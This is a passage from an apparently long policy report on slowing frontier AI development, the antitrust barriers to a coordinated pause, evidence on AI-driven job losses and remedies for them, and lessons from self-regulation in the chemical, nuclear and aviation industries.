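A pause of that length is much easier to accept if everyone pauses, for the reasons in the earlier example of two developers. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

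In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, though they didn't ask for an immediate one (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Without a way to verify compliance, developers would have to trust their rivals to keep an agreement to slow down.

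Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that developers must actually slow the improvement of their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety work.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
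3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators have begun work. Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The evaluators' independence is open to question. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to do the evaluations and will pay it $1 billion over five years, The American Conservative reports. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers of its Risk Reports shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year, so $200 million a year from Anthropic wouldn't make the whole firm dependent, but the managers in charge of the contract might still be reluctant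 to risk losing it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and a company that was behind would have an equally selfish reason to propose a pause, since it would need time to catch up. But Anthropic's lead suggests that someone other than the leading company should choose the speed and decide when the slowdown ends.

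### A common limit based on prediction

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' abilities and stay within them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or set a date for it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes. Altman linked the proposal to September's White House accord, in which the companies agreed to develop safety standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

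Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Exame reports the logarithm of each model's perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they would be.

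A perplexity limit is easier to check than a promise to be careful, but it has serious gaps. Developers use different data, so their scores aren't comparable unless everyone uses the same test. Perplexity also measures what a model learned in the first stage of training. Later stages, including the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August, can make the model far more capable without changing its score, so a developer could respect the limit and still build a model that is much better at hacking. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures, which would close some of the gaps but give the companies more to argue about.

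### Why American law may forbid an agreed pause

Even if the companies could settle on a limit, their lawyers might tell them not to. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains the problem, which arises in several steps:

1. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. It applies only if there is an agreement, so a company that stops by itself doesn't break it.
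2. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.
3. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Limits on output are a standard example, because customers usually pay more when competitors agree to supply less.
4. Developers that agree to pause are agreeing not to develop or release products. If a court sees this as a limit on output, the companies may never get to argue that the pause made people safer.

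The safety argument could fail even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that this would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress based the Sherman Act on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry can't decide otherwise. A court might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is much greater and falls mostly on people who buy nothing from the developers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damage.

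The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead analyzed several versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The table is based on that analysis.

| Arrangement | What connects the companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | No agreement | Low |
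| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | One company's failed test stops work at the others | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | Each promises the others to stop | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A law requires every company to stop | No agreement, only obedience to the law | Largely removed |

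The features that make a joint pause trustworthy also make it legally dangerous. If two developers promise to notify each other, open their data centres to inspection and pay a penalty for restarting early, each has good reason to believe that the other will stop. But the documents recording those promises would also help a prosecutor prove that the developers made an agreement and what its terms were.

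*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI researchers, like those for doctors and lawyers, could forbid its members to build unsafe systems without breaking antitrust law. The paper claims only that such a ban might plausibly be judged under the rule of reason, where courts weigh a restriction's effects on competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. The ban would also have to avoid directly affecting price or output. A ban on a particular unsafe practice might meet that condition, but a six-month halt to frontier training almost certainly wouldn't.

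Legal uncertainty may already be limiting more modest cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggested in Lawfare that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another about attempts to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. But collusion is a real danger too. Singh warns that Project Glasswing, the group of organisations to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos, could break antitrust law and needs supervision so that it doesn't become a front for a cartel.

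The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, and several respondents sought protection for AI safety work. Amodei's remark about legal obstacles to coordination suggests that the problem was still unsolved in September. New guidelines could describe the kinds of pause the agencies would judge under the rule of reason. That would help, but guidelines don't bind the courts, and state prosecutors and private customers could still sue.

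A statute would be more reliable than an agreement among developers. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when a model passed a certain threshold, each company would have to stop by law, without needing to agree with its rivals. Competitors are also generally free to lobby together, so they could ask Congress for a pause that they couldn't lawfully arrange among themselves. The statute would cover developers unwilling to cooperate, but it couldn't stop those beyond American jurisdiction.

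Congress would still have to define the threshold, and Anthropic's experience suggests this would be hard. The company wrote its own thresholds, had full access to its models and paid for extra research, but still couldn't tell whether some of the models had crossed them. A regulator with less information would face the same ambiguity, and would also be dealing with companies that could lose billions of dollars if it decided their models had crossed the threshold.

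## Labour-market studies on job losses, employers and governments

Slowing frontier training would do little for office workers, because existing models can already do part of their work. Unlike hacking or sabotage, job loss can happen without any company making a mistake. Suppose an agent can do the work of two of a hospital's six booking clerks. The hospital could keep all six, but it can't stop a clinic across town from cutting its own staff, which would leave the hospital with higher costs than the clinic. The developer could refuse to sell agents that replace clerks, but the hospital could probably buy one from another company.

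### How far AI has reduced employment

The best evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI has removed few jobs overall. *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds no widespread displacement. Among employers that use AI, 39% had added staff over the previous year and 11% had cut staff, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. Only 9% of those that had cut staff said AI played a major role in the decision, or about 1% of all employers using AI. Cuts were about as common among employers that don't use AI, at 12%, according to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*.

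Goldman Sachs estimates that AI eliminates 25,000 jobs a month in the United States by replacing people and adds 9,000 by making them more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). That is a net loss of around 16,000 jobs a month, or about 190,000 a year, which is roughly 0.1% of American payrolls.

Counts of announced layoffs are less useful. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 1,265 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). AI's ability to replace people didn't grow 16-fold in a month, and the counts depend on which cuts employers choose to attribute to it. They also leave out people whom employers would otherwise have hired.

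Young people seeking work in occupations exposed to AI may be the ones it has hurt most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring, and it persisted after excluding technology firms or allowing for rising interest rates.

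### Why studies of young workers disagree

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national household survey and didn't find it. Unemployment among recent graduates always jumps in summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers. Recent graduates' unemployment hadn't risen significantly, either by itself or relative to unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

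Both findings could be right. A graduate who fails to get an accounting job and works in a café is missing from the payrolls of an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. Moves like this also exaggerate the payroll gap, because they shrink one group and enlarge the other. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If five move from exposed jobs to other jobs, the groups become 95 and 105. Employment in exposed jobs is then about 10% lower than in other jobs, although nobody is out of work.

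Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, and in the San Francisco Bay Area. But people generally need a work history to claim, so the claims data miss graduates who never get a first job.

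An international study suggests that the junior share of the workforce can shrink even where companies are growing. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used job advertisements and employment records from 41 countries and found that this share fell after companies adopted AI, mainly because they hired more senior people. Kishan (2026), in *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles*, reports that senior employment rose 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell 3%.

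Hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI has probably slowed, but it is uncertain how much of the slowdown AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap between more and less exposed jobs shrinks when they allow for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in their payroll sample.

All of this is weak evidence about 2030. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, says that events so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) reports a Goldman forecast that AI could displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, though many of them would find other work. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses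 below 2–4% over five years.

### The training problem

When AI changes what a job requires, the obvious response is to retrain the worker, and many employers say they will. In a Conference Board survey of 775 business leaders, 68% expected training staff to work with AI to be a top priority, but only 11% had built AI's effects into workforce and financial plans across the whole organisation, according to Business News This Week's *Just 11% of Companies Have Fully Integrated AI Implications into Workforce Planning* (2026).

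Some of this is ordinary slowness, but economists have also long expected employers to underinvest in general training, which is useful at other companies too. Gary Becker explained why in *Human Capital* (1964). Once a worker has a general skill, other employers will pay for it, so the employer that paid for the training has to raise the worker's wage or lose them.

Suppose a $5,000 course would make a hospital clerk's work worth $4,000 more a year for three years. The total gain of $12,000 is well above the cost. But if the hospital pays for the course and rivals would then raise the clerk's pay by the full $4,000, the hospital has to match them and gets nothing back. If it can keep the clerk with a $2,000 rise, it gains $6,000 over the three years, which covers the cost. If there is a 50% chance that the clerk leaves after the first year, its expected gain falls to $4,000 and it won't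 pay for the course. The clerk could pay instead, but may not have $5,000 or know which skills will still be useful in three years.

In practice employers pay for a fair amount of general training, because changing jobs is difficult and rivals can't easily see what a worker has learned. Jozef Konings and Stijn Vanormelingen estimated in *The Impact of Training on Productivity and Wages* (2015) that training made Belgian workers 23% more productive and raised their wages by 12%, so employers kept a good part of the gain. In a Dutch call centre, Andries de Grip and Jan Sauermann (2012) randomly chose which staff got a week of training first, and the training improved their performance by about 10%.

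These studies mostly concern people improving at jobs that continue to exist. They are weak evidence that an employer can retrain a redundant booking clerk as a radiographer, and an employer with no vacancy for a radiographer has little reason to try.

The same problem may help explain why companies hire fewer juniors. A junior accountant's first years are partly training, and the routine work that AI now does used to help pay for it. A firm that stops hiring juniors can plan to recruit experienced accountants from its rivals later. If every firm does this, there will eventually be too few of them to recruit.

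### Charging employers for layoffs

When an employer lays someone off, others bear part of the cost, including whoever funds the person's unemployment benefits. The United States deals with this through experience rating, which most rich countries don't use. Each employer pays a state unemployment tax at a rate that rises if its former workers claim more in benefits.

Employers pay only part of the unemployment benefits their layoffs cause, because US states cap the tax that funds them. In California in 2025, the top rate was 6.2% on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or $434. An employer already at the top rate owes no more tax after another layoff, and employers that rarely lay anyone off make up the difference. Robert Topel estimated in *On Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance* (1983) that this undercharging accounted for about 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs, in which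 employers send workers home and later call them back.

Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole proposed a tighter link between layoffs and employers' taxes in *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection* (2008). In the simplest version of their model, an employer that lays someone off pays a tax equal to the unemployment benefits that person will receive. The employer therefore lays off a worker only when the worker's wage exceeds the value of their output by more than the tax.

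Suppose a hospital clerk who lost their job would need six months to find another and would draw $15,000 in benefits. Keeping the clerk for those six months would cost the hospital $30,000 in pay. The table shows what a hospital that cares only about money would do, depending on how much the clerk's work is still worth after an AI agent takes over part of it.

| Clerk's output | Saving from layoff | No charge | $6,000 charge | $15,000 charge |
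|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26,000 | $4,000 | Lay off | Keep | Keep |
| $22,000 | $8,000 | Lay off | Lay off | Keep |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | Lay off | Lay off | Lay off |

Without a charge, the layoff in the middle row saves the hospital $8,000 and costs the benefit fund $15,000, before counting the clerk's loss of pay. A charge of $6,000, or 40% of the benefits, isn't enough to prevent the layoff, but the full $15,000 is. In the last row, the layoff goes ahead even with the full charge, but the hospital covers the benefits.

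Blanchard and Tirole recognise that a company in financial trouble may be unable to pay the full layoff tax, which is also a weakness of liability. A worse problem for AI is that employers pay no layoff tax when they cut staff by leaving vacancies unfilled. According to Sostav, among employers that had cut staff because of AI, 38% did so by pausing hiring, 28% by layoffs and 31% by both. The tax also makes hiring riskier. If the hospital thinks there is a one in three chance that it will have to lay off a new clerk, the $15,000 tax adds $5,000 to the expected cost of hiring one.

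Andrew Johnston found evidence that employers respond in this way in *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand* (2021), a study of Florida companies whose tax rates rose after they had laid people off. The increases substantially reduced hiring and had no effect on further layoffs. A layoff tax might therefore protect a hospital's existing clerks at the expense of 22-year-olds looking for a first job, the group for which the evidence of harm from AI is strongest so far.

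### What public schemes have achieved

Governments can also pay employers to keep staff. Under short-time work schemes, a company cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais (2023) studied Italy's scheme in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*. They found that it cut hours per worker by about 40% at the companies that used it and raised employment there by a similar proportion. But the jobs didn't last once the subsidy ended, and when a downturn persisted, the scheme kept workers at weak companies when stronger ones could have hired them. The scheme is therefore useful in a temporary downturn but poorly suited to a permanent fall in demand for clerks.

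Wage insurance does more to help people move into new jobs. The American scheme was for workers aged 50 or over who had lost a job to foreign trade and took a lower-paid one. It paid half the difference in wages for up to two years, so someone who went from $48,000 to $40,000 would get $4,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers were roughly 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The scheme paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax receipts.

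The results for retraining are less consistent. Wage insurance was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which mainly offered displaced workers long courses and extended benefits. An official evaluation by Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet (2012) found that, four years later, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than similar unemployed people who had not taken part. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used differences in how leniently officials decided applications and found a much better result. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 while training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because which official an applicant gets is close to luck, while people who choose long retraining may have worse prospects to begin with. Even so, the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years.

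Training aimed at particular industries has a stronger record. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the year after training. The programmes screened applicants carefully and worked closely with employers, so the gains might shrink if a government tried to enrol everyone.

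### What AI companies have offered

Developers can contribute information that nobody else has. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude, which can show early which tasks they are handing over to it, but not who lost a job as a result. Amodei acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments have better data on job losses. California's tracker, for example, uses the state's own benefit claims.

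In June 2026 Anthropic promised $200 million to study AI's economic effects and test possible policies, and $150 million for an early-career fellowship, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026). The total equals about two days of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. Good trials would be valuable because evaluations of retraining disagree so much, but neither sum is a fund for retraining people who lose their jobs.

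Most of Anthropic's other proposals are for governments to carry out. Amodei's list includes wage insurance, training grants, better job matching and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. Anthropic's framework sets out responses for national unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level. At 10%, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritises more generous unemployment insurance and, if AI becomes a general substitute for labour, recommends that governments also consider paying companies to manage displacement gradually. Beyond that, Anthropic expects long-term income support to be needed. Amodei suggests financing a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

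The evidence for wage insurance is good, at least for older workers, but the retention incentive is more doubtful. If the hospital in the example got $8,000 for each of its six clerks and would otherwise have dismissed two, the public would pay $48,000 to save two jobs. A layoff charge could give the hospital the same reason to keep those two and would raise money instead of spending it, though a credit for every employee also makes hiring cheaper. Employers can also game such incentives. When the Netherlands gave companies an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over, Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek (2004) found that companies mostly postponed the training of people just under 40.

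National unemployment is also a poor trigger for action. The American rate was 4.3% when Anthropic published its framework and 4% in November, so it showed no sign of a problem, although the gap for young workers in exposed jobs had been widening since 2025. A trigger based on youth hiring would react sooner but give more false alarms.

Anthropic sells the product that may displace people, so it has an interest in having taxpayers in general bear the cost. It has at least raised the option of taxing its own industry. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

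### What a company can do alone

An employer can take some of these measures immediately, by retraining people for its own vacancies, reducing staff only as fast as people leave anyway, and continuing to hire juniors. RAND gives employers a similar role. The employer recovers part of the cost of these steps, and a hospital with steady income can afford them more easily than a call centre whose customers are switching to AI.

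Employers can do more by agreement. Under agreements between Swedish employers and unions, companies typically pay around 0.3% of their wage bill into councils that advise laid-off workers and help them find jobs. Every covered company pays, so a careful employer isn't at a disadvantage. Countries with weaker unions and employers' associations would probably need a law to get the same result. Wage insurance and income support need public money almost everywhere, and only a legislature can impose a layoff tax.

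Evidence from earlier shocks applies only partly to AI. The Harvard Gazette notes that researchers estimate competition from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007, with much of the damage in manufacturing towns. Elmendorf and two co-authors describe one AI scenario with about 3 million people out of work at any given time. Wage insurance only helps workers who can find another job, even a worse one, so it would help less if AI were reducing demand in many occupations at once. Retraining has a similar weakness, since AI might become able to do the new job before the worker had received the ten years of gains found in Hyman's study.

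Trade Adjustment Assistance also required officials to establish that a group of workers had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Doing the same for AI would be harder, because an employer can buy an AI agent, lose a customer and close an office in the same quarter. Employers would have a reason to blame AI more often if workers could get help only for job losses it caused, and would stop mentioning it if those losses were taxed. A scheme open to anyone who loses a job would cost more, but officials wouldn't have to establish the cause.

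## Studies of self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

No country has had laws on frontier AI for long enough to measure their effects, so the best evidence on how firms and regulators can share safety work comes from older industries. As with AI, the hazards in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation are technical, companies know more about them than officials do, and an accident can kill people who had no dealings with the company. In all three industries, companies have done part of the regulator's job, with very different results.

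### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the entire American chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company could do little alone to improve its reputation. In 1989 the industry's trade association created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

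Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). The codes specified what kinds of programme companies should have but let them choose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

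To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used a federal register in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and type of product, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a company as improving if its factories became cleaner relative to similar ones from one year to the next.

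Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was small, about 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, but so few companies did either that this test had little statistical power. In a separate test of total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

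The companies that joined were also dirtier than others of their size and type. They may have wanted the programme's good name without the expense of earning it. Or they may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. They looked for factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at a given plant. For instance, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey would give Dow Chemical more reason to join, but wouldn't clean up its plant in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year,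 so an increase of that size would cancel about four years of the decline.

The exact figure is doubtful. An earlier version with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee and found an effect between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. Both versions make a large reduction unlikely.

### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

The same two economists got a much more encouraging result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

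Before any adjustment, members had more accidents than non-members, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. After adjusting for differences such as how large and hazardous the plants were, and for companies' reasons for joining, the economists estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme and 1.32 with it.

That estimate needs some caution, because 4.31 is nearly four times non-members' actual rate and the result is significant only at the 10% level. A simpler method, which matches each member's plant to a similar non-member's, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a fall of roughly 30% compared with the members' actual rate. The main method showed no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

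Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on their research, suggest that the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution because accidents cost the company more. An explosion injures its workers, wrecks its equipment and raises its insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many explosions by taking more care. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and it brings the company little in return if the law doesn't restrict the chemical.

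The theory of externalities predicts this, and the same probably holds for AI. Pressure from other developers might persuade a company to fix an agent that deletes its customers' files, but is less likely to make it pay for safeguards that mainly protect strangers from hackers.

All of these results concern the older version of Responsible Care. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the programme has required every participant to get independent certification since 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's business school, Tuck, credits the research with Lenox for some of the improvement.

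### Nuclear operators and their shared fate

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another's plants. Roughly every two years, a team of experienced nuclear staff, some on loan from other companies, spends about two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, looks for weaknesses and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's.

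Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged this a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' shared fate, since another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The companies also had a financial stake in one another's plants, because the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for a nuclear accident, makes all reactor owners contribute if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it. The contribution can now reach about $160 million per reactor. The nuclear commentator Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's own insurer also charges less for plants with good grades.

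Accounts differ on how much the government contributed to INPO's success. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed it to the involvement of chief executives and to frank, private criticism, rather than to federal authority. Rees gave more weight to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

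The history of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, supports Rees. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the owner's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was closed and losing money.

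American reactors ran better after INPO was founded. They were running about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 they had been running more than 90% of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal. Deregulation and consolidation also contributed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that reactors' operating performance improved by about 10% when states deregulated electricity and a few companies bought up many of the plants. A reactor that rarely stops can still be unsafe. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

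The absence of another meltdown is fairly weak evidence that reactor safety has improved. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, cited an official estimate of a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. American reactors have gone thirty years since that report without one, but the chance of that was about one in three even if the estimate was right and nothing improved.

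POGO's main complaint was that the NRC had given in to the industry and left it to regulate itself. The NRC and INPO still work closely and wrote the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together. Sharing information may help both find problems. But because INPO keeps its grades private, the public can't easily tell whether the NRC relies too much on INPO's work.

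### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

In aviation, companies do some of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve parts of the design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these people individually, but since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed its own under organization designation authorization. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised their work.

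The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful, so that it could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but it still relied on a single sensor. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that Boeing hadn't updated important certification documents to reflect the change. As a result, FAA engineers based part of their assessment on the earlier, weaker version.

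In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had some warning from a simulator test in 2012, when one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond after the system activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, at least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test, and none told the FAA.

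The committee also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of respondents among the Boeing employees in these roles said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the new model.

The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than a second sensor or some simulator training would have. Boeing could afford to pay for the harm and couldn't hope to hide it, so by the economists' tests it had enough reason to be careful. But in those models, a company acts on everything its employees know. At Boeing, the people who knew about the danger and the people who decided what to tell the FAA had different reasons to speak up. The same could happen at an AI developer, where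 a few engineers may understand a fault that the executives would prefer to think is minor.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses for these roles. It can't delegate decisions about new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems like MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with delegated staff can face fines.

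Congress also ordered an expert review, which reported in February 2024. The experts thought that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder for managers to retaliate against delegated staff, but that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't put back the bolts that held it. The 2020 law mostly concerned design, so it did little about careless assembly.

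Delegation doesn't always fail. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person, and manufacturers' employees had helped certify nearly all of the aircraft. Many other things made flying safe in those years, including pilot training and a long tradition of investigating crashes. The Boeing case suggests that delegation becomes dangerous when the company manages the inspectors and the regulator can't tell what the inspectors have left out.

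### Which promises companies keep

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when promises to self-regulate lead to real improvement. Under a US federal policy, a company that finds and reports its own violations can receive a smaller penalty if it promises to correct them and prevent more. Using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, they examined whether sites that had made this promise then complied better with the law.

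Sites were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. General surveillance and a specific threat work differently because a company that knows inspectors may visit at any time has a lasting reason to behave, while one that signs a promise to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Companies that volunteered without a threat may also have been more conscientious to begin with.

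Sites with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. Voluntary promises on AI may therefore work worst for the careless developers that others worry about. The White House accord of September 2026 also seems to meet only one of the two conditions. The companies signed it without much threat of punishment, but it doesn't subject them to close government surveillance.

### Compulsory planning

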